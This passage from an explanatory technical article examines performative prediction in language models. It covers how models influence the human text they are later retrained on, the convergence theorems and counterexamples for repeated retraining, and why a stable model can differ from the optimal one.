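# When Retraining Converges: Language Models Trained on Human Data They Have Influenced

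## The retraining loop and how it is modelled

A retraining loop is the cycle in which a developer deploys a model, people respond to it, and the developer trains the next model on the data those people produce. Models that score credit, forecast traffic and recommend videos are part of such loops, as are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. Language models have an unusually broad influence on their own training data because they both learn from text and produce it. The theory of retraining loops is called performative prediction, and it is mainly about whether the cycle converges and, if so, where.

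For a language model, one turn of the loop goes roughly as follows. A developer trains the model to continue text, using a very large collection mostly from the web, and then adjusts it using people's judgements of its answers, a stage called post-training. After the release, people ask the model questions, have it draft their letters, paste its paragraphs into web pages, pick up some of its phrases and click on whichever of two answers they prefer. A new crawl of the web and a new batch of clicks record all this, and the developer trains the next model on that record. The next turn therefore starts with a population that the previous model has already influenced.

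### Three channels back into the data

The most visible channel is generated text that someone posts and a crawler collects. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

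In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The share was over a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes that a separate estimate for newly published websites was similar, at 35%. The gap between 10% and 24% is surprising because both teams used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, which should make the English-only figure higher. Some of the gap is probably due to statistical correction, since Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also estimated how many pages their detectors missed or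 flagged wrongly. Some may also be due to differences in how much editing each team required before counting a page.

Neither number measures the synthetic share of a training set, which is the fraction that earlier models generated. A page can contain a little AI text and a lot of human text, and developers filter what they crawl. The share also depends on which sites they crawl. In the first study, prevalence ran from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who favoured heavily linked sites would collect much less AI text than average.

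In the second channel, a person writes the text but writes or thinks differently because of the model, so even a perfect detector of machine writing would not flag it. Speech is a good place to look for this effect because people don't paste model output into conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) treats the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment and reports a rise in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, across more than a million hours of recordings. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a rise in unscripted speech, but a moderate one, far smaller than the spikes in written text. It cautions that many of these words may already have been growing more common, and that there is no way to observe how speech would have changed without chatbots. The contrast between speech and writing suggests that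 most of the written spike comes from the first channel, in which people use the tool to write, and that their own vocabulary is changing more slowly.

The evidence on opinions comes from experiments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. A survey after the task found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This is stronger evidence than word counts because the experimenters controlled the assistant's slant. It is unclear how much of such a shift would last until the next crawl.

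An experiment on judging faces, rather than on language, gives a rough sense of how much an algorithm can influence people's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether arrays of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They switched their answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed.

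The first two channels are hard to separate in practice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive use of a language model raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. Such an essay reflects both the model's text and a change in what the person intended to say, and the proportions can't be determined from crawled text. The channels are easier to separate mathematically. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the second channel as a pair of updates. Each writer keeps part of their old style and moves the rest towards a target that can depend on the model's output. The model then keeps part of its own old style and takes the rest from the writers' average. These updates form a closed loop even if no generated text enters the training set.

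Ratings and choices form the third channel. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe a platform that shows a user several outputs and lets them pick one. Outputs that match the user's current taste are more likely to be picked, and the picks become training data for the next model. Meanwhile, the user's taste drifts towards whatever the model mostly produces. Unlike a web crawl, this data can contain only outputs that the current model offered. The channels also influence one another. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* raises the possibility that training on human feedback led models to overuse certain words, and that speakers then began to adopt them.

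### From self-fulfilling forecasts to performative prediction

The worry that predictions can change what they predict is about a century old. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity and so change the predicted outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting work. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for predictions that make themselves come true. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when an app reports a clear road and so many drivers take it that it jams. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each kind. A prediction of hospital readmission defeats itself when it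 prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission, and a prediction of death fulfils itself when it leads doctors to withdraw treatment that would have prevented the death.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, answered the pessimists by showing that a forecast can come true even when publishing it changes the outcome. Their argument can be drawn as a square graph, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. This proves that such a forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting last year's error will ever reach it.

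Machine learning largely ignored all this until *Performative Prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues circulated in 2020 and revised in 2021. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something in the world instead of describing it (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Saying "I apologize", for example, is the apology. The 2020 paper also changed who receives the prediction. Morgenstern's forecaster issued one number to a whole economy, whereas a bank's model scores each applicant separately. A high score for default risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A chatbot likewise gives each user a different answer, and its effect on the data is the sum of many small effects.

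### Distribution map, performative risk and retraining

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces this with a distribution map, which assigns to each setting of the model's parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) the distribution of data D(θ) that arises once the developer deploys that model. For a language model, D(θ) would be the distribution of everything people write and choose while that model is in use.

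In its basic form, the map depends only on the deployed model, so the same model must produce the same data whether it is deployed today or in five years, and whatever models came before it. Perdomo and colleagues state this as a requirement, and it is a strong one for language, since people take time to change and may not change back. The map also excludes changes that would have happened without the model. In the hospital setting, Fybish and Susnjak distinguish the ageing of the population, an outside cause, from changes in patients' behaviour that the model causes; only the changes caused by the model belong in D(θ).

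A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one piece of data z. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution, so a developer can lower this risk either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

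Retraining ignores the second possibility. It treats the data at hand as given, finds the best model for it, deploys that model and starts again. If the developer goes all the way to the optimum each round, the procedure is repeated risk minimization:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here t counts the rounds, and "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces would reproduce it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. In general, neither property implies the other.

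### A running example

Suppose an opinion is a number, and a model m expresses the opinion m. Once the model is released, people's average opinion becomes a + b·m. The independent component a does not depend on the model. The feedback coefficient b is how far the average eventually moves when the model moves by one unit. Retraining fits the average, so the next model is a + b·m. This form comes from Hardt (2026). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* illustrates it with a video platform, where watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform prominently displays videos with high predicted watch time.

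If a = 1 and b = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 is followed by models at 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Each round adds half as much as the round before, because people shift by half of the model's last change and the developer trains the next model to match them. A model at 2 would stay there, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A value that an update leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, and performatively stable models are exactly the fixed points of retraining. Here the fixed point is a/(1 − b). The population also ends up at 2, although the part of its value that doesn't depend on the model is only 1.

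In this case, the starting point doesn't affect where the models end up. Starting from 10, they run 6, 4, 3 and so on, also towards 2. The gap between the two histories shrinks from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. An update that shrinks the gap between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor each round is called a contraction. A contraction has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point. The field's central convergence theorem gives conditions under which retraining is a contraction.

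The sign of b separates the two kinds of forecast that Morgenstern and Merton studied. People follow the model when b is positive and react against it when b is negative. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, successive models take the values 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, which alternate above and below the fixed point at 2/3.

The example simplifies the developer's problem in several ways. People finish responding before the next retraining, data is unlimited, and the fit is exact. The stable model is also optimal if the loss is squared error and the model does not affect the spread of opinions around the average. Nobody has measured b for a deployed language model, and 0.5 is just a convenient value. Later sections drop these simplifications.

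The example is closer to real language model training than it looks. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the text. Suppose that after some phrase people write "however" 30% of the time. A model that gives the word a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 0.611 on the choice between "however" and anything else. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.1 it is 0.765. The loss is lowest at the true frequency, so retraining with enough data and a flexible enough model returns the distribution of the data, just as retraining in the example returns the average. Hardt shows that the two cases share the same algebra. If m is the model's log-odds for a word (the logarithm of the odds that it comes next) and people's own log-odds respond as a + b·m, then cross-entropy retraining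 produces the same sequence of numbers as the example.

### Distances and notation

Researchers use two distances between distributions to measure how strongly people respond to a model. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Work here is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If every person's opinion shifts by 0.5 when the model shifts by 1, the distance between the populations before and after is 0.5. The sensitivity ε, which is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the model, is then also 0.5.

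Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If everyone in one population holds the opinion 2 and everyone in another holds 2.1, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1, but the total variation distance is 1 because the populations have no opinion in common. Total variation is therefore a poor measure of small shifts along a scale, but it is sensible for words or topics, which may have no natural measure of closeness. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, while Wei and colleagues, whose outputs fall into categories, use total variation.

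Notation varies across this literature. The letter β has four meanings: the smoothness of the loss in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the strength of feedback in Hardt, the speed at which tastes drift in Wei and colleagues, and the share of its old style that a model retains in Thejaswi and colleagues. The letter λ is the share of synthetic data in one source and the pressure to conform in another. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), which includes language modelling among its motivating examples, uses L for sensitivity. The table gives each symbol one meaning, and all later sections convert their sources' notation to match.

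| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| θ (m in the running example) | the deployed model | h or f in Hardt |
| D(θ) | distribution map: the data that arises once θ is deployed | |
| PR(θ) | performative risk | |
| ε | sensitivity: the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model | L in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* |
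| β | smoothness: the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the parameters | |
| γ | strong convexity: the least curvature of the loss in the parameters | |
| a | independent component | α times the stable signal f* in Hardt |
| b | feedback coefficient | β in Hardt |
| u | synthetic share: the fraction of a training set that earlier models generated | λ in Hardt; η in Wei and colleagues |
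| r | adaptation rate: the fraction of the remaining distance to their new behaviour that people cover in one time step | β in Wei and colleagues; α in Thejaswi and colleagues |
| k | cadence: the number of time steps between one retraining and the next | |

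## When retraining converges: sensitivity, smoothness and curvature

In the running example, retraining converged because people moved only half as far as the model did. A real model has many parameters and often a different loss, so one feedback coefficient can't describe the loop. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants, which measure how far the data move when the model changes, how much the training signal changes when the data move, and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Roughly, retraining converges if people's response is weak compared with the curvature of the loss.

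### The three conditions

Sensitivity describes people's response. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two parameter settings. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) paraphrases the condition as "Similar models lead to similar distributions". In the running example, ε = |b|. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Each applicant's features shift by ε times the model's weights on them, and ε is larger when features are easier to change.

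A population can satisfy the condition even if no individual responds gradually. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe a government that subsidises everyone below a threshold on a poverty score. Each person either gets the subsidy or doesn't, but a small change in the threshold affects only the few people whose scores are close to it. Here ε is proportional to the fraction of people who gain or lose the subsidy per unit of change in the threshold. The same may be true of writers who each either adopt or ignore a word that a chatbot uses often.

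Smoothness is a property of the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the list of the loss's slopes in each parameter, and it gives the direction and strength with which one piece of data z pulls on the model during training. A loss is β-jointly smooth if, for all data z and z′ and all models θ and θ′,

$$\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert z-z'\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta')\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

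Smoothness means that similar data pull on the model in similar ways, and that the pull changes gradually as the model moves. For a data point z and a model m, half the squared error, ½(z − m)², has gradient m − z. This changes by one unit per unit of change in either z or m, so the smoothness constant β is 1. The absolute error |z − m| is not smooth, because its pull has the same strength at any distance and abruptly reverses direction when the data point passes the model.

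Strong convexity sets a minimum on the curvature. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, for all z, θ and θ′,

$$\ell(z;\theta)\ge\ell(z;\theta')+\nabla\ell(z;\theta')^{\top}(\theta-\theta')+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2$$

The first two terms on the right describe the straight line (or flat plane) that touches the loss at θ′. The loss must rise above that line at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. This curvature limits how far the minimum moves when the loss changes, just as a marble in a deep bowl moves only a little when the bowl is tilted, while the same tilt would send a marble on a flat tray to the edge. Half the squared error has γ = 1. When γ = 0, the condition becomes ordinary convexity, which permits straight slopes and flat stretches. Developers can add curvature by penalising large parameters, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their simulation of logistic regression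 (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes).

These constants mean little on their own because each depends on the units of measurement. If a developer recorded the parameters in hundredths of a unit, ε and β (the change in the gradient per unit of data) would each be a hundred times smaller, and γ would be ten thousand times smaller. The ratio εβ/γ, which appears in the theorem, would stay the same.

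### The theorem and its proof

Let G(θ) be the model that full retraining returns when θ is the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions,

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and retraining is a contraction. There is then exactly one performatively stable model θ_PS, and retraining approaches it from any starting point θ₀:

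$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The proof tracks the distance between two models through one round of retraining. Suppose two developers deploy different models, θ and θ′, and each retrains once on the data that their own model brings about. By sensitivity, the two datasets are at most ε times as far apart as the two models.

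Next, we compare the average gradients on the two datasets at any single setting of the parameters. The best plan for moving one dataset onto the other pairs each piece of data with a destination, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance between the pieces in each pair. By smoothness, the gradients within a pair differ by at most β times the distance between its two pieces of data. Averaging over all pairs, the two average gradients differ by at most β times the distance between the datasets, which is at most εβ times the distance between the original models.

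Now let that setting be G(θ′), the second developer's new model. It minimises the average loss on the second dataset, so the average gradient there is zero. The average gradient on the first dataset at the same point is therefore at most εβ times the original gap. G(θ) minimises the average loss on the first dataset, and strong convexity makes the gradient of that loss grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from G(θ). The distance between G(θ′) and G(θ) is therefore at most εβ/γ times the original gap.

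For example, with ε = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, models that start 1 apart lead to datasets at most 0.3 apart, average gradients at most 0.6 apart and new models at most 0.6 apart. This form of the argument follows *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), which uses it for several models that share an environment. The original proof also covers parameters with a limited range, where the minimum can lie on the boundary and the gradient need not be zero.

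The proof ends with the Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions. Each retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before, so the steps shrink geometrically, their total length is finite and the models converge. Only one stable model can exist, because retraining would have to leave two stable models where they were and also bring them closer together.

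Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that full retraining needs smoothness only in the data, which can give a sharper result. Suppose the developer in the running example also penalises large values of m and minimises ½(z − m)² + ½m². The gradient is now 2m − z, which changes by 1 per unit change in the data and by 2 per unit change in the model, so the curvature is 2. Joint smoothness would require β = 2 and give the factor |b|. Smoothness in the data alone gives β = 1 and the factor |b|/2, which is exact because the retrained model is (a + b·m)/2.

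Most of these requirements are there to ensure that retraining reaches a stable model. Much weaker conditions guarantee that one exists. Perdomo and colleagues show that there is a stable model for any finite ε if the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region and the loss is convex and continuous. This resembles the square graph of the 1950s, in which an unbroken curve had to cross the diagonal somewhere. Under the full requirements of the convergence theorem, there is only one crossing, and ordinary retraining finds it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theorem doesn't require the model to be capable of perfect prediction, so a model that fits people badly can still be stable.

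### How many rounds it takes

In the running example with half the squared error as the loss, β = γ = 1 and ε = |b|, so the theorem's condition is |b| < 1. The bound is exact here, because two models that start a distance d apart are |b|·d apart after one retraining. Retraining therefore converges from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1.

The speed of convergence varies widely within that range. At b = 0.5, seven rounds cut the error at least a hundredfold, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. The same reduction takes 44 rounds at b = 0.9 and 459 at b = 0.99. A developer who retrained twice a year would need three and a half years at b = 0.5 and 22 years at b = 0.9. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence for some loops that would not get close to their stable model within any realistic period.

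A slow loop can also look settled when it isn't. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, the stable model is at 10. Retraining a model at 9 moves it only to 9.1, a change of 0.1, although it started 1 away from the stable model. In general, the distance from the model before retraining to the stable model can be as large as the latest change divided by 1 − εβ/γ. Retraining that returns exactly the same model proves stability, but a developer can conclude little from a small change without knowing roughly how strongly people respond.

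Imperfect training has a similar effect. Mahrous and Di Pietro consider retraining that misses the exact minimum each round. The loop still contracts, but each round adds a new error before the old ones have died out. If every fit in the running example came out 0.1 too high, the models would settle 0.2 too high at b = 0.5 and 1 too high at b = 0.9.

Limited data is one reason for such misses. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model with high probability, but their proof requires ε below γ/(2β), half the original threshold, and a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving the permitted error multiplies the samples by about a thousand, so the result would be useless for text. The exponential growth comes from estimating the whole distribution accurately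 in Wasserstein distance, which is more than training needs. A later result on single-sample updates avoids this growth by assuming a limit on the variance of the gradient.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Perdomo and colleagues also show what can go wrong when each condition is missing. In one example, the loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex. The model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the loss is β·y·θ, and each person's outcome y equals ε·θ. Suppose the first model is θ = 0.001. Then y is slightly positive, so the loss rises with θ and is lowest at −1. Once the developer deploys −1, y becomes negative, so the loss falls as θ rises and the next model is 1. The models alternate between −1 and 1 from then on. The only stable model is 0, and retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

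This happens for every ε above zero, so weak influence does not guarantee convergence. Even if the data move by only a millionth of a unit, the minimum moves across the whole range because the loss has no curvature. When data come from a fixed distribution, ordinary convexity is enough to reach a best model eventually, and strong convexity mainly makes training faster. In a retraining loop, strong convexity can determine whether the models converge at all. If the penalty (γ/2)θ² is added to the linear loss and εβ/γ is below 1, the next model becomes −(εβ/γ)θ. The models still change sign each round, but they shrink towards 0 by exactly the theorem's factor.

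The counterexample for smoothness uses a strongly convex loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², and again sets y equal to ε·θ. The first term decreases as yθ falls to −1 and is flat below that. If C is large, the minimum lies exactly at the kink, where θ = −1/y. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, a model at θ = 2 makes y equal to 0.2, so retraining moves the model to −5. That makes y equal to −0.5, so the next retraining moves it back to 2, and the models alternate between these two values. This example shows the effect of a kink less convincingly than the linear one, because with C = 40 the gradient changes by 40 units per unit of data even away from the kink, so εβ/γ would be 4 anyway.

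The sensitivity condition can fail either because people's response is too strong or because it jumps. The running example with a = 1 is a counterexample for strong responses. At b = 1, each retraining adds 1, so the models go 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. When b is above 1, a stable model exists but retraining moves away from it, as a later section on strong influence discusses. At b = −1, a stable model exists at ½, but models that start at 0 alternate between 0 and 1.

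Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the jump with a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared error. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. This could happen if doctors treated every patient whose predicted risk of an illness was at least 50%, and the treatment always worked. If the model predicts 1, doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill, so the next model predicts 0. Doctors then treat nobody, everyone falls ill, and the model after that predicts 1. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so there is no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same endless alternation and argues that such jumps are common because decision-makers often act on thresholds.

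*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, which Perdomo co-wrote, goes further and calls the theorem's restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". It cites evidence of thresholded decisions in medicine, education and online search. The criticism is fair for many systems, but the paper's claim that the distribution map jumps whenever people act on a threshold is too general. One patient's outcome jumps when that patient's score crosses the threshold, but the population's distribution jumps only if a small change in the model moves a sizeable group across together, as when many patients have identical records. If scores are spread out, the subsidy example applies and ε is finite, although it may still be too large for the theorem if many people are close to the threshold.

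### One gradient step per round

Full retraining finds the exact minimum each round. Large models instead learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also study repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes one such step, deploys the result and collects new data before the next step:

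$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}[\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)]$$

The step size η controls how far the model moves. If the parameters have a limited range and a step takes the model outside it, the developer moves the model back to the nearest permitted point.

The 2020 paper proved convergence only for ε below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)). Even with tiny steps, this limit is at most γ/(β + γ), which is half the threshold for full retraining when β = γ. The paper left open whether the difference was real or came from the method of proof. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a refined analysis later in 2020 showed that it came from the proof, because gradient steps of a suitable size also converge whenever ε is below γ/β, though more slowly.

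Comparing two gradients at the current model shows why. The first uses the data that the stable model would bring about, and following it would lead to the stable model. The second uses the current data, and it is the only one the developer sees. By the same argument as in the proof above, the two differ by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model. Strong convexity makes the first gradient at least γ times that distance. As long as εβ is below γ, the difference is smaller than the first gradient, so the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. The largest possible angle is 30 degrees at εβ/γ = 0.5 and about 64 degrees at 0.9. The difference also shrinks to zero as the model approaches the stable point, so it doesn't stop the model short of that point.

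In the running example, a gradient step moves the model a fraction η of the way towards people's current average, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − b). The table shows how many rounds it takes to cut the error a hundredfold.

| Feedback coefficient b | Full retraining | One gradient step per round, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | diverges | 10 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 459 |
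| 1.5 | diverges | diverges |

At b = 0.5 the original cutoff would be about 0.43, so the 2020 theorem on gradient steps doesn't cover this case, although the example converges. At b = −3, ε is three times the threshold. People react strongly against the model, and full retraining adjusts completely to each reaction, so it overshoots by more every time. A short step stops well before the overshoot. With b above 1, people move further than the model in the direction it is already moving, so smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. The theorem treats these cases alike because ε measures only the size of people's response, not its direction.

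Gradient methods can converge even if each round provides only one data point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state such a result, again for ε below γ/β, when the developer reduces the step size over time so that the noise averages out. The bound on the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, much more slowly than the geometric decline with exact gradients. The bound also contains the factor 1/(γ − εβ)², so with β = γ = 1, a loop at ε = 0.9 needs roughly 25 times as many rounds as one at ε = 0.5 for the same guarantee.

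Language model developers normally take a very large number of training steps on one collection of data and then deploy the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this lazy deployment, as opposed to greedy deployment after each step. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic compare the two on a noisy version of the running example at ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Greedy deployment did better when people's response was weak, while lazy deployment did better with strong responses and bad starting points. One comparison involved 50,000 greedy deployments and only 200 lazy ones. Lazy deployment with enough data comes close to full retraining, so the full-retraining theorem is the more natural starting point for language models. How long to wait between deployments also depends on how quickly people respond, which a later section covers.

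### Convergence above the threshold

The threshold γ/β can't be improved using the three constants alone. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that some loops satisfying the conditions shrink their error no faster than εβ/γ per round, so any better guarantee for full retraining must use more information about the loop. Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions "necessary and sufficient", but "necessary" here means only that if a condition fails, some loop with those constants fails to converge, even though others with the same constants may converge quickly.

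A small extension of the running example shows that retraining can converge even when the sensitivity is far above the threshold of 1. Suppose a model expresses opinions on two topics. People's average opinion on the first topic is 1 plus three times what the model says about the second, and their average opinion on the second is always 1. The sensitivity is 3. Yet the first retraining sets the model's second opinion to 1, the next sets its first opinion to 4, and nothing changes after that. The model strongly influences people's opinion on the first topic, but nothing it says changes their opinion on the second, so the influence can't build up over repeated retraining.

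Mahrous and Di Pietro generalize this idea to several models that influence one another's data. They record how strongly each model affects each of the others, then ask whether influence grows or fades as it travels around the network. Suppose four models form a ring and each one fits data that equal 0.6 times the next model's value. An earlier test takes the square root of the sum of the four squared sensitivities, which is 1.2, too high to guarantee convergence. But retraining does converge, because every gap shrinks to 0.6 times its size as it passes from one model to the next. This could matter for language models from competing developers, which are trained partly on the same web.

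The theorem can also be too cautious when there is only one model. In the credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 loan records with ten features, three of which applicants could change. The curvature was about 0.054 and the smoothness at least 2, so the threshold for full retraining was at most about 0.027. Of the values of ε they tried, only 0.01 was low enough. None was below the stricter 2020 cutoff for gradient steps, yet gradient descent still converged at the small values of ε and diverged at the large ones. The simulation therefore supports the general pattern but not the threshold's exact location.

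The condition is cautious partly because sensitivity is defined over every pair of possible models. An extreme reaction to a model that no developer would release would still raise ε. The constants also describe a population in which all the data respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that are only partly under the model's influence and finds that the contraction factor is proportional to the share that responds. If half the data came from a source that the model could not affect, a loop with εβ/γ = 1.6 would have a factor of 0.8, and the theorem would guarantee convergence.

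## Why a stable model need not be the best one

When retraining converges, it ends at a stable model. This model is the best one for the data produced under its influence, but it may not be the optimal model, which is the one with the lowest performative risk. The two are the same in the running example, where the model doesn't affect the spread of opinions. They differ when a model can make people easier or harder to predict.

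### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each person has a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome, which is 1 or 0. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μx + εθx, and the model predicts ½ + θx under squared loss. Here μ is the feature's effect without the model, and ε is how far people follow the prediction. They correspond to a and b in the running example. Retraining fits the true rate, so the next θ is μ + εθ, and the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε).

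To find the optimal θ, we can split the expected loss into the variance of the outcome and the squared gap between the true rate and the prediction:

$$PR(\theta)=\left[\tfrac14-(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)^2\right]+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta-\theta)^2=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table compares the two models for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
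|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Prediction at x = +1 | 0.643 | 0.75 |
| True rate at x = +1 | 0.643 | 0.675 |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Squared gap between rate and prediction | 0 | 0.006 |
| Performative risk | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated, since it predicts 75% for people whose true rate is 67.5%. This error adds 0.006 to its risk. But people partly follow the prediction, which moves their rate further from 50% and makes them more predictable, reducing the variance by 0.010. The optimal model therefore has a lower risk than the stable model, even though it describes people less accurately.

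If people reacted against the predictions instead, with ε = −0.3, the optimal model would understate the rate at x = +1, predicting 0.563 when the true rate was 0.581. A higher prediction would move the true rate closer to 0.5, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for fitting current data better and "steering" for making people easier to predict. Suppose a developer has deployed the stable coin model and tests the optimal one on the resulting data. The optimal model's loss is 0.241, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, so the developer would reject it. People's response would lower that loss by 0.016, to 0.225, but only after the optimal model was deployed.

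A developer who already had the optimal model could just as easily be misled into retraining it. Based on the existing data, the developer would expect retraining to reduce the loss from 0.225 to 0.219, but after deployment the loss would rise to 0.227. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality is also much harder to verify than stability, because it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

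The same gap between the stable and optimal models can arise with words. Suppose the probability that people use "however" after some phrase is 0.15 plus half the probability the model gives it. The stable model gives it 0.3, which matches people's usage, and has a cross-entropy of 0.611. The optimal model gives it about 0.1, which lowers people's usage to about 0.2. This model underestimates how often people use the word, but its cross-entropy is lower, at about 0.545.

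An optimal model can exist even where no stable one does. In the earlier example of doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, Perdomo and colleagues note that the optimal prediction is exactly 50%. This prediction is too high, because every patient gets the treatment and nobody falls ill, but any other prediction would be further from the outcome it caused.

### How far apart the two can be

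Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between the two models. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

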